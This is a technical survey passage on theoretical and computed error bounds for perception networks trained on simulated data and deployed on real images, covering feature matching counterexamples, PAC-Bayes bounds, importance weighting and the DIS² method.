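When a network can tell rendered images from photographs, the discrepancy term is close to 1. A natural response is to compare features instead of pixels. Features are the list of numbers that the early layers of a perception network compute from each image, and the final layers use nothing else. If training makes the features of simulated and real images indistinguishable to any discriminator, a bound applied to the features has a divergence of zero. Acuna and colleagues use adversarial training to work towards this.

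In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) use a one-dimensional example to show that matched features and a small simulated error do not guarantee a small real error.

### Two intervals laid on top of each other

Simulated inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half of that range. Real inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 in the lower half. The input could represent an object's brightness, with 1 meaning "pedestrian". The simulator renders only night scenes, where headlights make pedestrians brighter than other objects. The real camera films by day, when pedestrians are darker. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either setting.

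The feature map adds 1 to every simulated input and subtracts 1 from every real one, much as a developer might subtract the average brightness from each set of images. Both distributions are now uniform between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But a feature value of 0.75 belongs to a pedestrian in simulation and to something else in reality. Whatever a classifier outputs at 0.75 is right in one setting and wrong in the other, and the same is true at every other value. Hence, for every classifier h on these features,

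ε_S(h) + ε_D(h) = 1.

A classifier that makes no errors in simulation is therefore wrong on every real image. The theorem still holds, because λ, the joint error of the best single classifier, has risen from 0 to 1. In the table, H is the class of intervals, and each column uses a classifier that makes no errors in simulation.

| | Raw inputs | Matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated error | 0 | 0 |
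| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 |
| Full bound | 1 | 1 |
| Bound with λ left out | 1 | 0 |
| Real error | 0 | 1 |

The full bound is vacuous both before and after the features are matched. Matching lowers the divergence term from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the divergence, whereas estimating λ requires real labels. A developer who treats λ as negligible would report a bound of 0% for a classifier with a real error of 100%.

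Zhao and colleagues also give a simpler case, in which the features are the same constant for every image. These features also match perfectly, but they are useless even in simulation, so the developer would notice. In the interval example, the simulated error is zero, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

One proposed bound replaces λ with the labelling term, the average of |f_S − f_D|, but this term is also 1 on the matched features.

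### Features that discard information

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain why this can happen with any feature map. Fixing the features restricts the choice to classifiers that use only those features. The divergence cannot rise under this restriction because it is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and λ cannot fall because it is a minimum over classifiers. Training that lowers the divergence therefore does not guarantee a lower sum of the two.

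Their example has the same structure as the earlier headlight bug, in which headlights are on only by day in simulation and only by night in reality. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether the scene is dark. One network's only feature is whether headlights are on, and another's is whether the scene is dark. Half the images in each set show headlights and half are dark, so each feature has the same distribution in simulation and reality, and both networks can reach zero simulated error. On real images the darkness network is always right and the headlight network is always wrong. The divergence and the simulated error can't show which network is better, because both measures are the same for the two networks.

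Discarding information can also break the covariate shift assumption. In the interval example, one labelling rule is correct for all raw inputs, simulated and real. No such rule exists for the features, because a simulated input and a real input with opposite labels share each feature value. Johansson and colleagues point out that covariate shift on the inputs carries over to the features in general only if the feature map is invertible, so that the original input can be recovered from its features.

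They offer a different bound, which does not penalise every difference between the two distributions:

real error ≤ reweighted simulated error + lack of support + information loss.

The second term is large when many real features fall where simulated ones are rare. Simulated labels and unlabelled real images are enough to estimate the first two terms. The third, labelled "unobservable" in the paper, is the extra real error caused by what the features discard. In the interval example, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1.

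### Pedestrians in half of the simulated frames

The interval example depends on an unlucky feature map. A difference in label frequencies causes trouble for every matched feature map. Zhao and colleagues prove that

ε_S(h) + ε_D(h) ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²,

provided that d_labels is at least as large as d_features. Here d is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it compares the label frequencies in the two settings or the distributions of features. If pedestrians appear in 50% of simulated frames and 5% of real ones, the divergence between the labels is 0.205. With perfectly matched features, the two error rates then sum to at least 0.103.

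A simpler argument gives a much stronger result. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves it for classifiers that must give positive decisions at the same rate to two groups of people, and the same proof works for simulated and real frames. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, the network reports a pedestrian in the same share of frames, q, in both. Pedestrians are present in 50% of simulated frames and 5% of real ones, so the network's error rate is at least |0.50 − q| on simulated frames and at least |q − 0.05| on real frames. These add up to at least 0.45 for any q, so at least one of the error rates is 0.225 or more.

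A network that makes no errors in simulation has q = 0.50, so at least 45% of real frames produce a false alarm. If the frequencies were reversed, with pedestrians in 5% of simulated frames and 50% of real ones, such a network would miss a pedestrian in at least 45% of real frames.

Matching the features less closely does not rescue the bound. Let H include a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian". The shares of frames in which the best joint classifier reports a pedestrian can then differ between simulation and reality by at most half the divergence. Repeating the argument with this allowance gives

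½ div(S, D) + λ ≥ 0.45.

This holds for the raw images and for any features computed from them, so the 2010 bound cannot fall below 45% here, even for a network that never makes a mistake. For the bound to be as low as one in a million, the two label frequencies would have to agree to within one in a million. But developers often have good reason to make pedestrians common in simulation, because simulators are most useful for producing situations that are rare on the road.

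### What simulated labels cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, under some common assumptions, no learning method can avoid these failures, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it receives.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee learning? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
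| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

Each negative case includes a constructed problem on which, with probability at least one half, the learner's real error is at least one half.

Covariate shift with small divergence can be constructed from 2,000 points along a line, alternately real and simulated. Let H be the classifiers that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Any two of these disagree only on an interval, which contains almost equal numbers of real and simulated points, so half the divergence is only 0.001. All simulated points have the label 0, while the real points either all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point is both real and simulated, so none can have two different labels. The learner gets the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it outputs, the real errors in the two cases sum to 1, so one of them is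 at least one half.

Like the example of dark patches on the road, this construction limits what can be certified. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a real error of 0% in one case and 100% in the other. The data are identical in both cases, so any upper bound computed from them must be 100% to be valid in both.

In an example by Ben-David and colleagues with covariate shift and small λ, all the real inputs lie in a narrow region that contains perhaps 1% of simulated inputs. A classifier can be wrong throughout that region while adding little to its error in simulation, so λ is small whether the real labels there are all 0 or all 1, and the learner cannot tell which of the two holds. In a related pair of examples, the simulated data and the unlabelled real data are the same, but reweighting the simulated data to resemble the real inputs reduces the real error from 100% to 0% in one example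 and raises it from 0% to 100% in the other.

These results weaken covariate shift as a premise for camera images. Ben-David and colleagues observe that when possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the source and target data, so any labels are consistent with the assumption. No two camera images are identical pixel by pixel, so a developer can assume covariate shift on raw pixels without risk of contradiction, but the assumption then guarantees nothing.

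### How often this happens outside constructed examples

There is evidence for the objection that these are worst cases, and that labels on real roads are not swapped in just the way that makes a network fail. Johansson and colleagues cite results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, the same digits laid over random photographs. Training on MNIST alone gave over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M. Adding unlabelled MNIST-M images raised this above 80%, while training with MNIST-M labels gave over 95%. Matching helped a great deal, even though the two sets have no inputs in common.

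The problem with label frequencies does appear in ordinary experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained the adversarial method DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different label frequencies. In all four pairs, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Johansson and colleagues removed whole digit classes from the target data and found that DANN did steadily worse as the mismatch grew. When they kept DANN's features but refitted the final classifier with target labels, most of the accuracy came back, so the features still contained the necessary information and the errors came mostly from the classifier trained on source labels.

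*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger test, covering 13 adaptation methods and 560 pairs of source and target datasets, including images, text and tables. Popular methods often beat training on source data alone when label frequencies stayed the same, but tended to do worse when the frequencies changed severely. Balancing the classes during training and adjusting the final classifier to the estimated target frequencies often recovered 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy.

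The worst-case reply is reasonable for someone choosing a training method. A guarantee has to exclude the bad cases, and that takes further knowledge.

### Knowledge that rules out the bad cases

If a developer knows that pedestrians appear in 5% of real frames, they can reweight the simulated frames to the same frequency, and the 0.45 limit disappears. Reweighting does not help with the interval example, where half the labels are 1 in both settings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is zero there.

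*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds the missing condition that features must match separately within each class, so that simulated pedestrians resemble real pedestrians and simulated empty roads resemble real ones. The network's error rate within each class is then the same in simulation and reality. The paper also shows how to estimate the real label frequencies without real labels. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian in 90% of simulated frames that contain one, 2% of simulated frames that do not, and 6.4% of real frames. If p is the share of real frames that contain a pedestrian, solving 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.064 gives p = 5%, and the real error is 5% × 10% + 95% × 2% = 2.4%.

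The calculation fails if the condition does not hold. Suppose the network detects only half of real pedestrians. It then reports a pedestrian in 4.4% of real frames, and the same equation gives p = 2.7% and an error of 2.2%, but the true error is 4.4%. The developer would conclude that pedestrians were rarer than expected, when the network was missing half of them. Checking the condition within each class requires real labels.

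The guarantee in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar premise. It assumes that the features have the same distribution in both settings and that each feature value has the same label probabilities in both. Under these assumptions, every classifier on the features has equal simulated and real risk. The second assumption is false at every point of the interval example.

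Invertible features lose no information, so the third term in Johansson and colleagues' bound is zero. But they cannot create overlap between rendered images and photographs. If no rendered image is identical to a photograph, an invertible map never gives the two the same features, and a sufficiently flexible discriminator can still separate them. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that nearly invertible features lose less information, which would support training networks to reconstruct their inputs, but the conjecture does not quantify the loss.

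Assuming overlap on the raw inputs excludes the alternating points, but learning under that assumption can still require a lot of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled target data.

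Labelling real data is the most direct remedy. In the interval example, one labelled real image is enough to reveal the failure, because a classifier with no errors in simulation misclassifies it. In the pedestrian example, a network with matched features and no errors in simulation has at most a 0.25% chance of classifying all ten of ten random real frames correctly. Lower error rates take more labels to detect, by the rule of three.

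## Four bounds computed on digits and chest X-rays

If covariate shift and overlap both hold, a developer can estimate the real error rate from simulated data by weighting each simulated error by its density ratio. In *Practicality of Generalization Guarantees for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Neural Networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2022) asked whether any published bound gives a useful number for a neural network under these favourable conditions. They built two image tasks that satisfy both assumptions by construction and computed four bounds on them.

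### From 25 published bounds to four

Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 papers with domain adaptation bounds. None of the 25 had computed the value of its whole bound.

Many of the bounds use the HΔH-divergence, the discrepancy distance or another maximum over a whole class, and these maxima are intractable to compute for neural networks. In addition, 22 of the 25 bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without real labels, usually λ or a variant of it. These 22 include the bounds of Ben-David, Mansour and Johansson from the earlier sections.

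Three bounds remained. Two of them, one using an IPM and the other density ratios, measure the complexity of the class in ways that are intractable for neural networks. Only the third, a 2016 bound by Germain and co-authors, could be computed without changes, because it uses PAC-Bayes, a different theory of sampling error. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rebuilt the other two using PAC-Bayes. For comparison, they added an earlier bound by Germain and co-authors, although one of its terms requires labels for real data.

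### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

A PAC-Bayes bound grows with the distance that training has moved a network from a starting point, whereas the 2010 theorem has the same sampling term for every network in the class.

The bound applies to a classifier that, for each image, draws its network weights at random from a probability distribution. Its error rate, called the Gibbs risk, is the average error rate of the networks in that distribution.

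The theory uses two such distributions, a prior π and a posterior ρ. The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, but the posterior may, and it is usually centred on the trained weights. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. If both are normal with the same variance in every weight, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice that variance.

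With m labelled examples and any γ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior at once:

average true error ≤ (1/γ) × average measured error + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

For a network with 100,000 weights, 50,000 examples, γ = ½ and δ = 0.05, the KL divergence is 50,000 if training moves every weight by one standard deviation of the prior. The last term is then 50,003/25,000 = 2.0, so the bound is vacuous. If training moves every weight by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 500 and the term is 0.020.

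Training usually moves a network's weights far from their random starting point within a few passes through the data. A data-dependent prior shortens the distance between prior and posterior. Breitholtz and Johansson set aside part of the source images, 30% in many of their experiments, trained a network on them for one pass, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source images for five passes and centred the posterior on the new weights. To keep the bound valid, they computed it only on the images they had not used for the prior.

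If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero, and the bound reduces to an ordinary test of a randomly drawn network on held-out images.

### Four ways to account for the shift

The importance-weighting bound multiplies each source error by its density ratio. Let β be the largest density ratio. The PAC-Bayes theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, so Breitholtz and Johansson divide the weighted loss by β, apply the theorem, and multiply the result by β again:

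average real error ≤ (1/γ) × weighted simulated error + β (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

This bound accounts for the shift through β, which multiplies the sampling penalty, and has no discrepancy term. With β = 11, the penalty of 0.020 from the example becomes 0.22.

The MMD bound leaves the simulated errors unweighted and adds the distance between the two sets of inputs:

average real error ≤ (1/γ) × simulated error + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m) + measured MMD + 2√(K/m) × (2 + √ln(4/δ)).

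K is the largest value of the kernel, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel they used. The last term covers the error in measuring the MMD and is 0.037 with 50,000 images from each side.

The MMD bound doesn't need overlap, but it assumes that each network's expected loss, as a function of the image, is one of the functions the MMD maximizes over. With a Gaussian kernel, a function of norm at most 1 can change by 1 only between images at least 1.18 kernel bandwidths apart. Read strictly, the assumption therefore excludes ordinary classifiers, whose loss jumps at the decision boundary. Breitholtz and Johansson consider the assumption more plausible when the loss is smooth, but say it can't be tested without overlap and compare it to assuming a small joint error.

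*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) describes the other two bounds. Both start from two networks drawn independently from the posterior. If a random network is wrong on an image with probability p, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) and are both wrong with probability p². Half the first probability plus the second is p, so the error rate is half the disagreement rate plus the joint error. Here "joint error" means the rate at which two random networks are both wrong, not λ. Counting disagreements on real images requires no labels.

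- The additive bound starts from the simulated error and adds half the change in disagreement between simulation and reality. It also adds the change in the joint error, which requires real labels.
- The multiplicative bound measures half the disagreement directly on real images. It then adds the simulated joint error multiplied by β, so a joint error of 2% becomes 22% when β is 11. A further term covers real inputs that never occur in simulation, and it is zero under overlap.

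Averaging over the posterior makes the disagreement term smaller than half the HΔH-divergence, which uses the worst pair in the class. But if the posterior is concentrated on a single network, the additive bound is trivially true, as the 2010 bound is when H contains only one network.

The additive bound also applies only to tasks with two possible labels. In *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) point out that the bound's proof fails with more than two labels, because two networks can then both be wrong and still disagree. They prove a bound for any number of labels and study it on more than 12,000 trained models, but it also contains a joint error that can't be computed without real labels.

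### Mixing datasets so that the assumptions hold

In the first task, the networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in a mix of MNIST and MNIST-M images. For the digit 0, the source received 1/12 of the MNIST-M images and 11/12 of the MNIST images. The MNIST-M share rose by 1/12 with each digit, reaching 10/12 for the digit 9. The remaining images formed the target. The density ratio is largest for zeros from MNIST-M, which are eleven times as common in the target as in the source.

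The second task used two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The source combined CheXpert with 20% of ChestX-ray14, 246,072 images in total. The target was the other 89,696 images from ChestX-ray14. The networks had to recognise X-rays labelled "No Finding". For a ChestX-ray14 image, the density ratio is 4 × 246,072/89,696 = 10.97, again about 11.

Breitholtz and Johansson trained a modified LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network, and the much larger ResNet50 on each task. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds and drew five pairs of networks from each posterior to estimate the averages. They reduced most of the X-rays to 32 × 32 pixels.

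### Which bounds fell below 1

Data-dependent priors made some of the bounds informative; without them, all four were vacuous on both tasks. The additive bound was the lowest overall, but it requires real labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as low and was the tightest of those that use only observable quantities.

The multiplicative bound was generally higher because it multiplies every joint error by the largest density ratio, including errors on images that are rarer in the target than in the source. Importance weighting gives those errors a low weight.

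The distance between inputs dominated the MMD bound early in training. This distance depends only on the two sets of images, so training does not reduce it. Computing it on learned features could make it smaller but could also hide errors, as in the example of the two intervals.

All the bounds eventually rose during training as the posterior moved away from the prior. The network with the lowest bound was generally not the one with the lowest real error, so the bounds were not useful for deciding when to stop training.

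The X-ray result is less encouraging for simulation than it first appears. The target contains no CheXpert images, so their weight is zero, and every ChestX-ray14 image in the source has the same weight. The weighted source error is therefore the error rate on the 22,424 labelled ChestX-ray14 images in the source, which are a random sample from the target distribution. The equivalent in a simulation study would be for one in eleven "simulated" images to be a labelled real photograph. A developer with that many labelled photographs could keep them out of training and test a single network on them directly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would then add only √(ln 20/44,848) = 0.8 percentage points to the measured error rate at 95% confidence.

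The digit task involves more genuine reweighting, but its source also contains every kind of image found in the target.

### A random network and exact weights

A PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to a network drawn at random, whereas a car or robot normally runs one fixed network. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard way to convert the guarantee to one for a fixed network. The fixed network's real error is at most the Gibbs risk plus the probability that the fixed network and a randomly drawn one disagree on a real image. Unlabelled real images are enough to estimate that probability. If the Gibbs risk is at most 10% and the disagreement is 1%, the fixed network's error is at most 11%, apart from sampling error.

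PAC-Bayes is useful when labelled source data are scarce and the same images must be used for both training and the bound. A developer with a simulator can instead generate fresh labelled data for the bound after training. The developer can then put both the prior and the posterior on the finished network, which makes the KL divergence zero. The remaining difficulty is the density ratio.

Breitholtz and Johansson knew the density ratios because they had mixed the datasets themselves. They warn that even a small error in estimated weights may change the bound considerably. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, derive a limit on this effect. For a 0-1 loss, the resulting error in the estimated real failure rate is at most

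(root-mean-square error of the weights) × √(simulated failure rate).

They trained a network to estimate the ratio between two one-dimensional normal distributions whose means were half a standard deviation apart, using 10,000 samples from each. The root-mean-square error was 0.127. Adding constraints that the true ratio must satisfy reduced the error to 0.080, still above their target of 0.05. For a system with a simulated failure rate of one in 10,000, an error of 0.080 allows a mistake of up to 0.080 × 0.01 = 0.0008, which is eight times the simulated rate. The actual mistake may be much smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

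The less accurate network had also passed the checks on the weighted mean and variance, so passing such checks does not show that the weights are right. When the distributions were further apart, the learned network underestimated the largest weights. Underestimating them is dangerous for a safety claim because they belong to conditions that are much more common in reality than in simulation.

### Density ratios for images and for scenarios

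The two image mixtures overlap by design, but rendered images and photographs hardly overlap. A discriminator gives a lower bound on the largest density ratio between them. If it classifies 99% of real images and 1% of rendered images as real, then the images it classifies as real are 99 times as common in reality as in simulation, so the largest density ratio is at least 99. The sampling penalty of 0.020 from the earlier example becomes at least 1.99, which makes the bound vacuous even with no errors in simulation. If no rendered image could also be a photograph, the density ratio would be infinite.

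Breitholtz and Johansson name a standard benchmark with the same problem, in which a network trained on photographs of house numbers must read handwritten digits. Much of the theory does not cover such cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the density ratio is bounded or known exactly.

One response is to compute the weights on learned features, as in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026). Its analysis assumes that the density ratio between the features is bounded and that the features keep all the information relevant to the label. Checking the second assumption again requires real labels.

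Importance weighting is more promising for scenario parameters. A simulator draws a speed, a distance and a type of weather for each run, and cars on the road can record all three. Suppose an emergency brake has to stop for a stationary car. Engineers sort the encounters into four combinations of approach speed and the distance at which the stationary car comes into view. The simulator draws each combination equally often, and the engineers take the real shares from driving logs.

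| Encounter | Simulated share | Real share | Density ratio | Failures in 1 million simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed, long distance | 25% | 70% | 2.8 | 5 |
| Low speed, short distance | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 25 |
| High speed, long distance | 25% | 9% | 0.36 | 50 |
| High speed, short distance | 25% | 1% | 0.04 | 2,500 |

The simulated failure rate is 2,580 in a million, or 0.258%. The weighted failures are 14 + 20 + 18 + 100 = 152, so the estimated real failure rate is 0.0152%. The brake is a finished system, so the KL divergence is zero. With β = 2.8, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.86 chosen in advance, the importance-weighting bound is

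0.000152/0.86 + 2.8 × 3.0/(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 × 1,000,000) = 0.000212, or 0.0212%.

The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 45%, so the simplest bound from the first section would give 45.3%. Importance weighting gives a far smaller number because it accounts for where the failures occurred.

A log of 10,000 encounters can be large enough. If 100 of them combine high speed with a short distance, the real share of such encounters is at most about 1.18%, with 95% confidence. Using 1.18% instead of 1% raises the estimated failure rate only from 0.0152% to 0.0170%.

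The calculation still relies on covariate shift, which here means the brake fails equally often in simulation and reality within each of the four groups. Suppose the real failure rate at high speed and short distance is 3% instead of 1%, because the simulated camera is too sharp or the simulated tyres grip too well. The overall real rate is then 0.0352%, above the supposed guarantee of 0.0212%. The rates could also differ because real distances within the "short" group are shorter than the simulated ones.

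The bound must account separately for encounters that the simulator never produces. If they make up 0.1% of real encounters, and nothing is known about how the brake handles them, the bound of 0.0212% rises by 0.1 percentage points, almost five times its original value.

Describing the scenario in more detail makes the groups more alike in simulation and reality, but it also increases the density ratio. If 20 independent parameters each have a largest ratio of 1.5, the largest combined ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Enabe and Provasi use the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of unweighted samples that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. For a normally distributed parameter whose real mean differs from the simulated one by μ standard deviations, the effective sample size is e^(−μ²) times the actual one. When μ = 0.5, this fraction is 78% for one parameter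 but e^(−5), or 0.67%, for 20 independent parameters each shifted by that amount, so a million simulated runs give the precision of about 6,700 unweighted samples.

### Bounds computed in 2025 and 2026

Computed bounds for neural networks are still loose, even without distribution shift. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) notes that older bounds could guarantee only that the error was below 200%. Informative PAC-Bayes bounds now exist for relatively small image networks with large training sets and for some language models. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) still describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary test set.

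*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for single trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training and test images come from the same distribution.

| Network | Test error | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.2% | 57.9% |
| ResNet50 | 23.9% | 49.8% |
| ResNet152 | 21.7% | 46.8% |
| SwinTransformer B | 16.4% | 43.1% |

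These bounds are informative for a task with many classes, but they exceed the test error by 25 to 28 percentage points before accounting for simulation.

Enabe and Provasi obtained much tighter values under shift, in a one-dimensional example where they supplied the true density ratio. The true risk, an average squared error rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was about 0.02. Their bound was between 0.08 and 0.12 after 100 samples and between 0.03 and 0.05 after 1,000. It holds simultaneously for all sample sizes from 100 upwards, so an engineer can keep checking it and stop whenever it is low enough. They also tested the method on real tabular data, where in one case the bound held less often than guaranteed. They link this to label shift, which violates their covariate shift assumption.

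Ariq and colleagues combined PAC-Bayes with the MMD to decide whether an updated model would have a lower real error than the model already in use. Their bound can be used even when the loss is outside the MMD's class of functions. It multiplies the MMD by the norm of a function that approximates the loss, then adds twice the approximation error. A separate term accounts for changes in the correct labels.

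The method worked on constructed problems with only a few possible inputs. In one, the updated model was worse on the source data but better on the target data. A version of the bound that used the direction of the shift accepted the update in all 1,000 repetitions, while the version based only on the size of the MMD never did.

On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest types, the method rejected every update. Some would have raised the error, by up to 2.75 percentage points, but a direct test with 10,000 target labels found small improvements among the rejected updates. On artificially corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the transfer term alone averaged 45.9 percentage points. Ariq and colleagues call that result "structurally vacuous" and say their theorem does not validly apply there, because the corruptions break its assumption about labels.

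## One classifier at a time on eleven image benchmarks

The 2010 theorem covers every network in a class at once, although a developer deploys only one. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) bounds the error of that one network. Its method, DIS², uses labelled source images, unlabelled target images and a second, simpler classifier trained to disagree with the network. The method needs no density ratios, and its bound contains no λ. Rosenfeld and Garg computed the bound on 11 image datasets, and it nearly always held for networks trained without adversarial matching.

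### Replacing the true labels with a critic

Let h be the finished network and y the correct labelling, which the method takes to be the same in simulation and deployment. For any other labelling h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = D(h ≠ h′) − S(h ≠ h′).

An error is a disagreement with the correct labelling, so D(h ≠ y) is the real error and S(h ≠ y) is the simulated error. Therefore

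ε_D(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y).

This holds exactly, but Δ(h, y) is only another name for the gap between the two error rates, and computing it takes real labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y with a classifier that they can train, which they call the critic. The critic h′ should agree with the network on simulated images and disagree with it on real ones. If its discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labelling, then

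ε_D(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′).

Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of simulated images, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of simulated images and 9% of real ones. The discrepancy is 8 percentage points, and adding it to the 2% error gives a bound of 10% before any allowance for sampling error.

Rosenfeld and Garg's discrepancy, like Acuna and colleagues', always uses the network under test as one of the two classifiers. They compare it with the HΔH-divergence on a small set of circles and squares. Two linear classifiers combined separate source from target perfectly, so the older HΔH bound is vacuous. Under their discrepancy, a linear critic has to disagree with the network on the target while agreeing with it on the source, and the best one reaches a discrepancy of only about 0.5.

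### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

The method assumes that the simple critic it trains produces at least as large an error gap as the correct labels do. The argument is that the critic is trained to disagree with the network on real images, while nobody chose the correct labels for that purpose. The critic doesn't have to find the network's actual mistakes. If the network is wrong on the 2% of real images that show a dark patch, it is enough for the critic to disagree with it on a different 2% of real images and on no simulated ones.

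Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, citing earlier evidence that linear functions of a network's features can stay accurate under large shifts. If every simple labelling that fits the source labels implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labelling.

The guarantee depends entirely on this judgement about plausibility. Since Δ(h, y) is the real error minus the simulated error, assuming Δ(h, y) ≤ Δ(h, h′) is equivalent to assuming the bound itself, up to sampling error, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. The theorem proves only that a finite number of images is enough to estimate the right-hand side. Vincent and colleagues similarly assumed that the real failure rate exceeded the simulated one by at most α. DIS² improves on that by computing the allowance from real images, so an engineer doesn't have to choose it.

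Because of the equivalence, researchers with target labels can sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption held for a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this on shifts with at least 500 target images, for networks trained without adversarial matching, and allowed a one-in-a-million chance of error. They confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for critics trained on features and 25.7% for critics trained on the network's outputs. The remaining cases were inconclusive. The check requires target labels, so it is useful mainly for research on the method.

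### Training the critic

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the network and divide the simulated and real images into a training part and a held-out part. Only the held-out simulated images need correct labels.
2. Run the network on every image. Record its answer and either its features or its logits, which are the scores it computes for each class before choosing the highest.
3. Train a linear critic on these numbers to agree with the network's answers on simulated images and disagree with them on real images.
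4. Repeat the training from several starting points and with several settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
5. On held-out images, add the network's simulated error, the critic's discrepancy and a sampling term.

Step 4 matters because a badly trained critic makes the bound smaller, so the bound may be reassuringly low but wrong. This failure is harder to notice than poor optimisation in ordinary machine learning, which produces a model with a visibly high error.

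The choice of inputs for the critic has a similar effect. A network typically has far more features than classes, so a critic trained on logits has less freedom than one trained on features and usually gives a tighter bound. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. As they removed directions, the bounds kept shrinking until many fell below the true error. An overly restricted critic takes longer to learn to agree with the network on the source, which is a partial warning sign. They built a score from this that correlates roughly with how tight the bound is, but it doesn't show how far the critic can safely be restricted.

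### Coverage and accuracy

The 11 datasets include satellite images from different years, tissue slides from different hospitals, corrupted photographs, and drawings of objects that the network had seen only in photographs. Rosenfeld and Garg trained networks with five methods, two of them domain-adversarial, and set δ = 0.01. They report coverage, which is the proportion of cases in which the true error is no higher than the predicted error, and mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two.

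They compare DIS² with four methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, all using the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes. The highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

- Average Confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence on target images as the accuracy.
- Difference of Confidences (DoC) adds the drop in mean confidence to the source error. If mean confidence is 97% on simulated images and 94% on real ones, a simulated error of 2% becomes an estimate of 5%.
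- Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) finds the threshold at which the share of source images below it equals the source error. The share of target images below the same threshold is the estimated target error.
- Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) uses the Wasserstein distance between the class probabilities on target images and the labels of source images.

| Method | Coverage, no adversarial training | Mean absolute error | Coverage, adversarial training | Mean absolute error |
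|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.017 | 0.108 |
| DoC | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| ATC | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.084 |
| COT | 0.256 | 0.069 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| DIS², features | 1.000 | 0.281 | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| DIS², logits | 0.989 | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 0.756 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.064 |

An estimator that overestimated error as often as it underestimated it would have a coverage of about 0.5. The four competitors' coverage is well below that, so they usually predict fewer errors than the network makes. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that these methods overestimated accuracy most when the true accuracy was low.

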